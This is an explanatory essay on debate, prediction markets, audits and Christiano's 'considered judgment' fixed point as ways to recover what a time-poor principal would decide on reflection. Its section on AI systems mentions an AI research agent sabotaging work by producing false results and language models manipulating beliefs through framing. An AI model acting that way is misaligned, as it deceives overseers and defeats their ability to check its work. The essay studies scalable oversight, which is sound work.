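# Debate and market mechanisms for eliciting what a principal would endorse on reflection

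## The problem of a principal with too little time to decide

Many people and institutions have to make more decisions than they can think through. A foundation rules on hundreds of grant applications, and an executive acts on reports from departments she has never visited. Their decisions may differ from the ones they would have reached after a month with the evidence. Economists and AI safety researchers have proposed mechanisms for reaching the more careful decision without the month of study. Some pay forecasters to predict what the decision-maker would conclude after study. Others make people who disagree bet on that conclusion, or have advocates argue against each other in front of the decision-maker. In an early related proposal, Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) suggested betting markets on disputed scientific questions. Much of the later work, which is concerned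 with AI systems, first appeared in blog and forum posts.

The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf others decide. The *assessor* is the person whose *careful verdict* settles a question. This verdict is the answer the assessor would give after adequate time, information and argument. The assessor is often the principal too, though a foundation's board might appoint someone else to study the question. It is hard to say how much time, information and argument is adequate, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a formal version of the careful verdict.

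### The absentee billionaire

Christiano also posed the best-known version of the practical problem, a puzzle about a billionaire named Hugh. Hugh wakes once a day for ten minutes and spends ten million dollars in that time. Christiano leaves Hugh's goal open: he may want humanity to flourish, or to build the world's tallest building, or to preserve the rainforest. Hugh has commissioned a system for using his ten minutes, covering what to look up, whom to talk to and where to send the money. Its designers may write him a manual and spend a few hours explaining it, but after that they cannot help him.

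Christiano judges a system by comparing it with *perfect delegation*, an imaginary arrangement in which Hugh can pay people to make satisfying his goals their own goal, and to pursue it as effectively as they can, with no more expense or difficulty than hiring them for similar work. Hugh would then hire the best team that money could buy. The team would look for opportunities, evaluate them, and use perfect delegation itself to get them carried out. A real system succeeds if Hugh does nearly as well with it as he would have with perfect delegation. He need not do as well as an all-knowing donor would, because people working under perfect delegation can still be ignorant or make mistakes, even though they are always trying to do what Hugh wants.

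Hugh is awake for ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year, and in that time he allocates $3.65 billion. If studying one large grant properly took him five hours, that would use all his waking time for thirty days. He could study twelve grants a year if he did nothing else.

Christiano calls Hugh's situation a caricature of a problem found nearly everywhere, such as when philanthropists make grants, voters elect representatives and executives manage companies. In his view, organisations that try to carry out a written mandate tend to end up with bureaucracy, coalition politics and crude rules, and often the best anyone can do is leave the decision to the most capable person they trust.

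### Why the obvious arrangements fall short

Hugh could hire experts to spend the money, but choosing them is the same kind of decision as choosing the grants, and he has the same ten minutes for it. If he hires a recruiter to choose them, he has to choose the recruiter. The experts may also have different values from his. Rainforest biologists know far more than Hugh about rainforests, but they have their own views about which species and field stations matter. Christiano asks how a donor can make funding decisions in a field without implicitly taking on the values of the people who work in it. A small organisation can get by with staff who share its founder's aims. Christiano described the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, as doing this at the time, but how well it would work at a larger scale was an open question.

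Paying for results would spare Hugh some of this. Hanson (1995) compared the options of a patron of science and found advantages in prizes. If the quality of research is easier to judge afterwards than beforehand, a patron who offers a prize can take less care in selecting and monitoring her expert advisers, and need not monitor the competitors at all. If nobody claims the prize, she loses only the cost of offering it. A prize might almost be enough if Hugh wanted the tallest building, since anyone can measure height. Human flourishing is harder to measure, so Hugh would have to measure something else and reward that, and people would supply it instead of flourishing.

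The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* illustrates the problem with ordinary shopping. If a buyer does not notice a product's flaw, the flaw does not affect whether he buys it, and the maker has no incentive to fix it. The post claims that most goods have such flaws most of the time, and attributes to Christiano the view that this is rare. Its author and Christiano have argued the point at length, using single-hose portable air conditioners as the example. How common unnoticed flaws are matters a good deal for delegation in general, because payment by results works fairly well when buyers notice flaws. It matters less for Hugh, who has only ten minutes a day and will miss even flaws that an ordinary customer would catch.

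Hugh's remaining option is to listen to people and back whoever is most convincing. Hanson complained that universities already do this by rewarding academics mainly for telling a good story, which favours the eloquent, who know how to persuade by ignoring contrary evidence. A rule against lying would not be enough to protect Hugh. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how an overseer interprets it, and cites work in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on directly false claims. Hugh's modesty may make things worse. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who believe that an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

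Some experiments have tested the danger of relying on a single persuasive adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews studies in which a judge hears either one adviser, whom the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time, or two debaters defending opposite answers. The judges were less accurate with the lone adviser. Where the advisers were human, many of the errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to bring up.

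### Paying for the careful verdict

Experts, prize-winners and persuaders get paid according to what Hugh, the principal, thinks after ten minutes. They could instead be paid according to what he would think after five hours, but he can rarely spend that long. The mechanisms therefore have him think carefully about only a few cases and use incentives to make that thinking influence the answers in all the others.

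In an *audit*, the assessor examines a case in full to settle bets or train a predictor. Suppose Hugh picks one grant in a hundred at random and studies it properly. Forecasters don't know beforehand which grant he will pick, so they have reason to forecast his verdicts on all hundred carefully. But the audit shows only what Hugh concludes after study. If he would still be mistaken after five hours with the evidence, a good forecaster will predict the mistake.

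Camerer and colleagues tried something close to this with published research. Before repeating 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, they opened a betting market on which findings would hold up. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018), the market predicted the results very well. A replication, like Hugh's five hours, takes much more time and effort than a forecast. But unlike Hugh's traders, these traders could count on every bet being settled, because the team went on to replicate all 21 studies.

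In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay according to how a question is settled. The simplest kind, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) call winner-take-all in *Prediction Markets*, pays $1 if a given event occurs and nothing if it does not. Suppose the event is that Hugh approves a proposal to buy forest land after spending five hours on it, and the contract trades at 60 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of approval is 70% expects to make ten cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is 50% sell and push it down. Hugh can read the price at which trading levels off as a probability that he would approve.

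Markets are attractive partly because dismissing a claim in one means risking money. Hanson gives the example of geologists in the 1910s and 1920s who called Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift impossible. In a market, Wegener could have offered a bet at odds of one to four, in effect claiming that the theory had at least a 20% chance of vindication. The geologists would have had to bet against him or let that estimate stand.

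Reading the price as a probability requires some assumptions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings. Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that even then the price only narrows the traders' average belief to a range. If everyone stakes the same sum, purchases and sales balance at a price of 60 cents when 60% of traders think the event more likely than the price implies and 40% think it less likely. If the optimists are all barely above 60% and the pessimists are at zero, the average belief is about 36%. If the optimists are certain and the pessimists are barely below 60%, it is about 84%. The price is the midpoint of that range. These are extreme cases, and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* finds that for a broad class of models the price is usually close to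 the average belief. That is probably good enough for Hugh, unless his decision depends on a few percentage points.

**Proper scoring rules.** A market needs several traders. If Hugh has only one forecaster, he can pay her by a formula, but the obvious formula rewards her for exaggerating. Suppose he pays her $1 for each percentage point she gave to the verdict he actually reaches. If she believes the chance of approval is 70%, she expects $58 from reporting 70% and $70 from reporting 100%.

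A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting her true probability. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, is the standard example. Write *q* for the reported probability, and let the outcome be 1 if Hugh approves and 0 if he rejects. Scaled to $100, the payment is 100 × (1 − (outcome − *q*)²). The same forecaster, who still believes 70%, now faces these payments:

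| Report | If Hugh approves | If Hugh rejects | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 70% | $91 | $51 | $79 |
| 90% | $99 | $19 | $75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $70 |

Whatever she believes, she earns the most on average by reporting it honestly. If her true probability is *p*, reporting *q* instead costs her an average of 100 × (*q* − *p*)² dollars, which is zero only when *q* = *p*. But the table also shows that reporting 90% when she believes 70% costs her only $4. If a high forecast makes Hugh more likely to fund the proposal, and she stands to gain more than a few dollars from that, the scoring rule will not give her enough reason to be honest. Hugh's grants run to millions, so he would have to make the payments large or use forecasters with no stake in whether a proposal is funded.

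The third device, debate, keeps the advocates and gives each of them an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version designed for AI systems, in which two agents play a zero-sum game. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Finally, a human judge picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

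Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The debate can be short because the judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought most worth contesting, rather than every consideration for and against each place. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test by experiment in each setting.

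Debate can be combined with predictions of what the judge would conclude. Irving and colleagues expect people to have too little time to judge every debate, and suggest training a predictor on human judgments to decide most of them. In Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers*, the disputing parties bet on what the assessor will conclude, and she hears their arguments only if their disagreement remains large enough.

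### AI systems whose work people cannot check

Christiano finds philanthropy and the control of AI particularly interesting cases of Hugh's problem. If machines come to make most decisions, faster and more often than people can follow, everyone will be roughly in Hugh's position. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, the principal has ten programs, each as capable as a person. One or two are probably helpful and the rest may be malicious, and the principal has to settle their disputes while spending almost no time on them.

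The problem already arises in training. Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of, so if the judges approve of work with hidden flaws, the training rewards those flaws. AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the task of giving accurate feedback when judges have limited skill and time. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for twelve hours in a sealed data centre, replaces one or two weeks of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. They consider the risk that it sabotages the research by producing false results. They propose debate as the training method, but say that a strong safety argument based on debate is not yet possible. They also restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions and exclude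 any that involve value judgements, so Hugh's question of what to do with the money would be outside their scope.

The volume of AI output adds to the difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before experts become unable to understand its content. Hugh has the same problem, because he could follow any one of his grants if he had the time. They also write that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. They propose sampling pieces of work and questioning the staff responsible. This resembles an audit in Hugh's sense, but it tests whether people understand the work and relies on other methods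 to check the work itself.

How useful a mechanism is to Hugh or to such a company depends on whether its prices, forecasts and winning answers match what the assessor would have concluded after proper study, and on what keeps them matching once participants can cite earlier results as evidence or argue about the rules.

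## What "endorsed on reflection" is taken to mean

Forecasters can't predict what Hugh would conclude after proper study until someone decides what counts as proper study. People who write about these mechanisms have meant at least three different things by it, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same grant.

### Three targets

The simplest target is the verdict Hugh would reach after a fixed amount of study, such as five hours. This is practical because he can actually produce that verdict, as he does in every audit. But five hours is arbitrary. If he would approve the forest purchase after five hours but reject it after eight, once he had reached the land survey, it is unclear why the five-hour verdict should count.

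A more demanding target is the verdict Hugh would reach after hearing every relevant argument. Debates like Alice and Bob's over Alaska and Bali aim at roughly this. The philosopher John Rawls set a similar standard for moral thinking, in which a person should consider every set of principles that might plausibly fit her judgments, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this state. Hugh can't audit this verdict either, so a mechanism that aims at it has to settle bets on a less demanding target. His verdict might also depend on the order in which he hears the arguments.

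Hugh might instead want answers that further reflection would leave unchanged. This condition applies to his answers as a set. He must still hold his view of the forest purchase after reconsidering it alongside his views on the sellers, the land title and rainforests in general. Answers can be stable in this way even if he has missed an important argument. Suppose a dam planned upstream will flood the land, but Hugh never thinks to ask about dams. He approves the purchase, reconsiders it alongside all his other answers, and approves it again, although he would have rejected it if he had heard every relevant argument.

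### Considered judgment

Christiano's formal definition uses stability. *Implementing our considered judgment*, his post on the website Arbital, starts from the fact that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. For example, predicting how long a flight will take requires knowing about the weather, the crew and the traffic at the destination airport, and judging the crew means judging each of its members. Having the right answers to all the related questions first would help to get one answer right.

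He represents questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte each. Let *J* be any function that reads a question and immediately returns an answer. Now give Hugh a question and a few days to work on it. He can reason, write programs, run experiments and consult a friend, and he can also call *J* on any question he likes. At the end he writes down his answer. *R*[*J*] is the function that returns, for each question, the answer Hugh would write with *J* on call. Everything else stays the same, so it is always the same Hugh living through the same few days, with only the question and *J* varying. *J* is Hugh's *considered judgment* if

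*J* = *R*[*J*].

For every question, *J* immediately returns the answer Hugh would reach after a few days with *J*'s help. A set of answers that a procedure returns unchanged is a *fixed point* of that procedure.

Christiano thinks of *R*[*J*] as an improved version of *J*, since Hugh can call *J* as often as he wants and should do at least as well as it does. If *J* returns "no idea" to everything, *R*[*J*] consists of Hugh's unaided verdicts after a few days, which is the fixed-study target again. If those verdicts then replace *J*, the next *R*[*J*] consists of the answers Hugh would reach with help from copies of himself who had each spent a few days on a related question. Each repetition adds a layer of helpers, and at a fixed point, adding another layer doesn't change the answers.

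Christiano later gave the idea a shorter name, HCH, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in 2016. The person is again called Hugh, and he can consult a machine that answers exactly as he would if he could consult the machine. Christiano calls this the best way he knows to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgment, though he says it has plenty of problems. He also describes versions that replace the perfect imitation with a trained predictor or a market.

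In the comments on that post, a reader called cousin_it asked what ten layers could achieve if each person had one day and could ask the layer below ten questions. Christiano guessed that they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least in a slightly stronger version of the scheme, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The ten layers together contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but nobody works for more than a day. The disagreement is therefore about how finely hard thinking can be divided among people.

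Considered judgment is easier to check than the verdict Hugh would reach after hearing every relevant argument. To test a candidate for *J*, one can pick a question, get *J*'s answer, let Hugh work on the question for a few days with *J* on call, and compare his answer with *J*'s. Christiano's proposed training method does this about 1% of the time. Considered judgment doesn't extend to facts Hugh can't find out. If the question is exactly how much Mars weighs, his answer will be accurate only if he already knows enough to work it out or can collect the information in a few days. Christiano doubts that this is a serious drawback, because the right answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment.

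Christiano says that a person for whom *J* = *R*[*J*] has reached a *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman proposed the underlying method in 1955, according to an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He argued that people justify rules of inference by testing them against particular inferences they accept, and give up some of those inferences when they conflict with rules they refuse to abandon. Rawls named the method in 1971 and applied it to justice, where a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they agree. In a *narrow* equilibrium, she mostly makes her initial judgments consistent. In a *wide* one, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and may change her mind completely. Wide equilibrium thus requires both stability and hearing every argument, whereas Christiano's equation requires only stability. Christiano also uses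 "considered judgment" for the judgment a person ends up with, while Rawls uses it for the judgments she starts from, which she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain.

### Why a fixed point always exists

The equation might not have a solution. Suppose Hugh decides to answer one yes-or-no question by looking up *J*'s answer and writing the opposite. Then no *J* that gives a definite answer to that question can equal *R*[*J*].

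The solution is to let *J* answer at random. If *J* returns yes with probability *p*, Hugh writes yes with probability 1 − *p*, and the two are equal when *p* is one half. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves the same puzzle for computer programs. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult the device. One program in the paper asks the oracle what the program will output, then outputs the opposite. The oracle answers at random, with equal chances, so the program outputs 1 half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the only consistent resolution.

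For the general case Christiano appeals to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Take a finite-dimensional set that is closed, bounded and *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Any continuous function from this set into itself leaves at least one point where it was. To apply the theorem to Hugh:

1. Files of limited size allow only a finite number of questions and answers, though an enormous one. A randomised *J* is therefore a finite list of probabilities, one for each pairing of a question with an answer.
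2. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, and a mixture of two lists is another list of the same kind.
3. *R* turns each list into another one. A small change in *J*'s probabilities makes only a small change in Hugh's, because he can make only so many calls in a few days and the chance of any particular series of replies is a product of *J*'s probabilities.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, at least one list satisfies *J* = *R*[*J*].

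If there is only one yes-or-no question, a graph of Hugh's probability of answering yes against *J*'s shows that the two must be equal somewhere. Both probabilities run from 0 to 1, and the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal.

The existence proofs for reflective oracles use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. They need the more general theorem because these oracles report only whether a probability is above or below a threshold, so the answer can jump as the probability crosses it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) allows the oracle to answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. The proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) again relies on mixtures of probabilities being probabilities.

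These theorems establish very little about quality. A *J* that approves half of all grants at random might satisfy the equation if Hugh used it foolishly enough.

### Why there may be many

Suppose Hugh always looks up *J*'s answer about the forest and copies it. Then every probability of approval *p*, from 0 to 1, satisfies the equation. A little independent work leaves only one solution. If he ignores *J* one time in a hundred, studies the purchase himself, and approves it in 80% of those cases, then *p* = 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99*p*, so *p* = 0.8.

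The problem is harder to see when it involves several questions and Hugh handles each sensibly. He might trust a biologist if her field station has a good record, and trust the record if he trusts the biologist, who compiled it. Trusting both and trusting neither are then both fixed points.

Fallenstein and colleagues found the same multiplicity in game theory. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each driver chooses by consulting a reflective oracle about what the other will do. One oracle leads both drivers to keep left, another leads both to keep right, and a third leads each of them, in effect, to toss a coin, and all three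 are accurate about what the drivers will do.

Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique reflective equilibrium. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, tested this with a computer model. Their simulated thinker has a set of commitments and a theory meant to account for them. The model scores each combination by how well the theory fits the commitments, how simple the theory is, and how faithful the commitments are to the initial ones. The thinker revises the theory and the commitments in turn until neither changes, and Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always stops. In one of their four worked cases, two rival principles suited the starting commitments equally well, so there were two best end states, and the thinker reached one or the other by random choice. Across 500 random starting points, the process reached a best state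 95% of the time and otherwise stopped at a position that scored worse than another available one. The model has only seven sentences and their negations, so these percentages may not carry over to real deliberation, but it shows that a thinker can stop revising at a position that is worse by its own standards.

When cousin_it objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird, Christiano agreed that there is a whole class of solutions if questions can lead back to themselves. He wrote that if one of those solutions is bad, people need to do work to rule it out.

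### Chess, with and without loops

For some questions, the only stable answer is the correct one. Christiano's example is whether White can force a win from a given chess position. If the game is over, Hugh can read the answer off the board. If it is White's turn, he can ask *J* about the position after each legal move and answer yes if *J* returns yes for at least one of them. If it is Black's turn, he can ask the same questions and answer yes only if *J* returns yes for all of them.

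If *J* = *R*[*J*], we can work out *J*'s answers backwards from checkmate. When Black is in checkmate, Hugh can see it and answers yes without any help, so *J* must return yes too. When White can give checkmate in one move, one of the positions Hugh asks about is the checkmate. *J* returns yes for it, so Hugh answers yes whatever *J* returns for White's other moves. When Black has three legal moves and each allows White to give checkmate at once, *J* returns yes for all three resulting positions, so Hugh answers yes again. The same reasoning extends to wins that take thirty moves. Hugh only needs to know the rules of chess and look one move ahead.

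This works only if every line of play ends. Suppose that in position A it is White's turn, and the only move that doesn't lose leads to position B. In B it is Black's turn, and Black's only move that doesn't lose leads back to A. By Hugh's method, White wins from A if White wins from B, and wins from B if White wins from A. The game is a draw, so the correct answer to whether White wins is no for both positions. But a *J* that returns yes for both also satisfies the equation, and so does one that returns yes for each with 37% probability.

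The same difficulty arises in the mathematics of games. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) discusses games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. In one example, two positions lead to each other, and any value satisfies the equations as long as both positions share it. The true value is the smallest solution. To find it, one assigns 1 to the target and 0 to everything else, then updates the values repeatedly. The two positions stay at 0 because no value from the target reaches them, but they could stay at 1 if they started there.

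Another remedy is to consider only games that are sure to end. *Fixpoint Theory* (2021) says many authors do this to guarantee a single solution. Hugh can get the same effect by adding a move limit to his question. Whether White can win from A within 40 moves then depends on whether White can win from B within 39, and so on until no moves are left. Christiano says handling drawn games in chess is not hard.

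These remedies help less with grants. In chess it is safe to start by assuming that neither side wins, because a game that nobody wins is a draw. But if Hugh starts by assuming that the biologist is unreliable, he will end up distrusting both her and her station, and if he starts by assuming that she is reliable, he will end up trusting both. The equation gives him no reason to prefer either starting point. Limiting the number of steps doesn't help much either, since he still has to make some judgment about the biologist when the steps run out.

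### The four-year-old

Few questions divide up as neatly as chess, but Christiano thinks a person with *J* could still make a lot of progress on messier ones. To find the best of 1,024 proposals, Hugh could ask *J* for the best in each half and compare the two. Each of those questions splits the same way, so ten layers of questions cover all the proposals, and no step is harder than comparing two of them. He could also ask *J* which method to use or what he has overlooked.

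Christiano's own first doubt is that this depends on the person. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's snap answer, because the child wouldn't know what to ask or what to do with the replies. An adult with a few seconds per question would do no better. A much cleverer being might see an adult with a few days the same way, as someone who has a good procedure but isn't smart enough to carry it out.

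Christiano replies that there may be a threshold, which he calls *universality*, and that adults given a few days have probably crossed it. Unlike the four-year-old, they know to ask questions such as "How should I approach this question?" and have time to take in the answer. The child would play terrible chess even with considered judgment to consult, whereas an adult would probably play perfectly. Even if there is no such threshold, he adds, our considered judgment is probably much wiser than we are.

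He suggests that the threshold might come from error correction. Suppose an argument depends on 100 yes-or-no answers and Hugh gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is about 37%. If he works out each answer three times and takes the majority, the chance rises to about 97%. But someone who gets 60% of the answers wrong would get about 65% wrong after taking the majority of three, so checking makes things worse. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but Hugh may well make the same mistake in all three attempts.

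The chess example is weaker evidence than it looks, because chess has final positions that anyone can recognise and an exact rule for combining the answers, and political economy has neither. In a later post, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define the property for question-answering systems in general. Roughly, a system is universal if an observer would trust it over any simpler computation. Suppose the system estimates that a dam will cost $50 million and a simpler computation estimates $80 million. An observer who knows both figures should expect the cost to be about $50 million, and should likewise favour the system's estimate of every other quantity.

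The definition, which Christiano calls preliminary, depends on who the observer is. He can consider a debate judged by Alice universal only if he believes Alice knows everything he knows. He also expects that people would behave badly if given arbitrarily complex inputs, so he would limit what they see, but this would cut them off from some of their own knowledge. It is therefore unclear whether adults have crossed the threshold.

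### An answer that spreads

The other main doubt is about answers that influence the person who reads them. Christiano describes a shortcut, which he calls dangerous, in which Hugh searches for the best proposal, then asks *J* the original question and keeps whichever proposal is better. Suppose his search finds the best one only once in a thousand attempts. If *J* returns it with probability *p*, Hugh ends up with it with probability *p* + 0.001 × (1 − *p*). This equals *p* only when *p* is 1, so at the fixed point *J* always returns the best proposal. But "best" here means whatever wins Hugh's comparison. If his search could ever turn up a worthless proposal so persuasive that he preferred it to all the others, then by the same arithmetic *J* would always return that one instead.

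In the extreme case, some answer *V* works like a virus. Anyone who reads *V* answers whatever question they are working on with *V*. If *J* returns *V* to every question and Hugh consults *J* every time, then Hugh writes *V* every time, and *J* = *R*[*J*].

Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because Hugh can answer some questions directly and it isn't clear that any file could have such an effect on him. Christiano is more concerned about partial versions, in which a misleading answer distorts some of the answers that depend on it, and those distort others. This is more plausible when Hugh searches huge numbers of possible answers or when questions depend on each other in a circle. Christiano proposes very detailed scrutiny as a defence. Hugh could work slowly, repeat his comparisons in different ways, and ask before each step whether it might introduce an error. Before opening an answer,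 he could ask whether looking at it would lead him to make a mistake.

A difficulty with this defence is that Hugh would put these safety questions to *J* as well. If *J* returns *V* in response to every question, it returns *V* when he asks whether an answer is safe to read. The checks can help only if he can do some of them without *J*, or if *J*'s replies to them are simple enough to be harmless to read, such as a bare yes or no, though a yes could still be wrong.

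If no amount of scrutiny is enough, Christiano would fall back on sets of questions that never lead back to themselves, as in chess with a move limit. Hugh would then answer the simplest questions without consulting *J*, so *V* could not sustain itself. He could no longer use the shortcut of asking *J* the question he is working on, or let his views of the biologist and her station depend on each other. Even then, a persuasive but worthless proposal could still win an ordinary search.

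## Predicting the assessor and checking a sample

The simplest mechanism relies on random audits alone. Hugh pays forecasters according to how well they predicted his verdicts on the grants he audits, and acts on their forecasts for the rest. The forecasters may be people, traders in a market or a trained AI model.

### Paying more when audits are rare

If Hugh studies one grant in a hundred, any single forecast will probably earn nothing, so a forecaster may not bother with it. He can make up for this by paying more when he does audit. Let *S* be her payment under a proper scoring rule and *a* the audit rate, meaning the chance that he studies a given grant. He pays *S*/*a* on the grants he audits and nothing on the others. On average she receives

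*a* × (*S*/*a*) + (1 − *a*) × 0 = *S*,

which is what she would get if he audited everything. Reporting her true probability gave her the highest average *S*, so it still does. She would also have reason to be honest if he paid plain *S* on audited grants, but the reason would be weaker. At an audit rate of 1%, reporting 90% when she believes 70% would cost her 4 cents instead of $4.

The drawback of scaling is risk. The table uses the quadratic rule from earlier and a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports it. The standard deviation measures how far a payment typically is from the average.

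| Audit rate | Payment if Hugh audits and approves | Payment if he audits and rejects | Average payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $91 | $51 | $79 | $18 |
| 10% | $910 | $510 | $79 | $244 |
| 1% | $9,100 | $5,100 | $79 | $807 |
| 0.01% | $910,000 | $510,000 | $79 | $8,110 |

The variance is the average of *S*² divided by *a*, minus the square of the average of *S*. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so when audits are rare, cutting the audit rate by a factor of 100 makes the standard deviation about ten times larger.

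People who dislike risk stop reporting honestly and shift their reports toward 50%, which makes their payment depend less on the verdict. Suppose the forecaster has $10,000 and cares equally about each doubling of her wealth. If she believes the probability is 70%, her best report is about 66% at an audit rate of 1% and about 62% at 0.01%.

Hugh can remove much of the risk for a forecaster who covers all 100 of his grants by always drawing exactly one to audit. She then always gets paid, and if she forecast 70% for each grant, she receives either $5,100 or $9,100. If he instead decides separately whether to audit each grant, with a 1% chance each time, there is a 37% chance that he audits none and pays her nothing.

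The calculation also assumes that Hugh's choice of audits doesn't depend on what he would conclude. Suppose he would approve 60% of one kind of proposal, but the ones he would reject attract complaints, which make him three times as likely to study them. He would then approve only a third of the proposals he audits. Forecasters who earn money only on audited proposals would report 33%, and Hugh would undervalue the proposals he never studied.

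### Doug and the spam

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a market of this kind for removing spam and scams from social media. Users upvote or downvote a post by betting money on what a moderator would decide about it. The bets are at even odds, so if users put 40 ether (Ethereum's currency) on approval and 30 on rejection, only 30 of the 40 can be matched, and each upvoter risks three quarters of what she offered. Readers' software can hide any post with more money against it than for it.

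Doug may have time to inspect fewer than 0.01% of posts, and can do so a day or two after they appear. Everyone who bet on the other posts gets their money back. Buterin argues that users still have a reason to bet promptly on every post, since Doug might inspect any of them.

At that rate, users have little reason to bet. Someone who is 60% sure of winning an even-odds $100 bet expects to gain $20 if Doug inspects the post, so her overall expected profit is $20 × 0.0001, or $0.002. If she could earn 5% a year on her money elsewhere, tying up $100 for two days costs her about 2.7 cents, more than ten times as much. She would have to stake $50,000 to expect a profit of one dollar. Multiplying the payments by 10,000 wouldn't work here, because the money comes from other users, and someone who lost a $100 bet would owe a million dollars.

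One of several improvements Buterin mentions is for Doug to choose posts with probability proportional to the money bet on them. Suppose there are 10,000 posts with $100 on each, and Doug inspects one. A scammer puts $10,000 on his own post, and a user who is 95% sure it is a scam bets $10,000 against him. If Doug chose at random, her expected profit would be 90 cents. If he chooses in proportion to stakes, the post has about a 2% chance of inspection and her expected profit is about $176. This gives users more reason to bet against posts that someone is spending heavily to promote, but it does little for an ordinary post with a few dollars on it.

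A forum could also require each poster to bet a small sum, such as $0.50, on their own post. At Doug's inspection rate, a spammer expects to lose only a two-hundredth of a cent per message. The bet deters him mostly by tying up his money, since sending a million messages would require $500,000 for a day or two.

Alternatively, the platform could subsidise the bets. If it paid $10,000 to the successful bettors on the one post in 10,000 that Doug inspects, it would spend an average of a dollar per post, and bettors would have a dollar's incentive to look at each one.

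Even odds give nobody a reason to bet early, so Buterin considers an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it as people trade. Early bettors then get the best prices, but someone has to fund the program for every post. As a compromise, he suggests starting each post with bets at slightly worse than even odds and using the difference to fund a market maker once enough people have bet.

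Doug himself could abuse the scheme, because he knows what he is going to decide and can bet on it. Buterin would replace him with an organisation whose members vote publicly. He isn't worried that it would be slow, since it would rarely have to act. He also wants to limit the scheme to clearly malicious posts. On more subjective questions, he thinks votes should express the community's opinion rather than its prediction of a moderator's opinion. This objection applies less to Hugh, who is spending his own money to find out what he would think.

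### Virtual moderation

Christiano proposed *virtual moderation*, a version for online forums that doesn't need betting. A trusted moderator judges a small share of the comments, and a machine learning model predicts how the moderator would judge the rest. The model relies mainly on users' votes, and it learns to give more weight to users who usually agree with the moderator. At the time, Christiano thought machine learning wasn't nearly good enough to judge comments from their text. Today's language models can read the comments, but people can learn to write comments that fool them.

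In the discussion of the proposal, a reader described an attack. The attacker creates several fake accounts, or *sockpuppets*, and finds or writes comments that the moderator is sure to hide. On each of these comments, account 1 votes up, account 2 votes down, and so on in a fixed pattern. The model learns to predict "hide" when it sees this pattern. The attacker can then repeat the pattern on any comment he dislikes.

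Christiano replied that certain learning algorithms have a mathematical guarantee that limits the damage. Their total error over any sequence of comments is at most slightly worse than if they had ignored the attacker's accounts from the start. Sockpuppets therefore can't do much harm to the average prediction, but the errors can still fall on one target. If the model is wrong about ten comments in a thousand, all ten could be criticisms of the same person. The guarantee also compares predictions on the same set of comments, but an attacker can add comments that are hard to judge. The reader suggested that an attacker could flood the forum with so much spam that ordinary users tire of voting on it, leaving the model with only the sockpuppets' votes to learn from.

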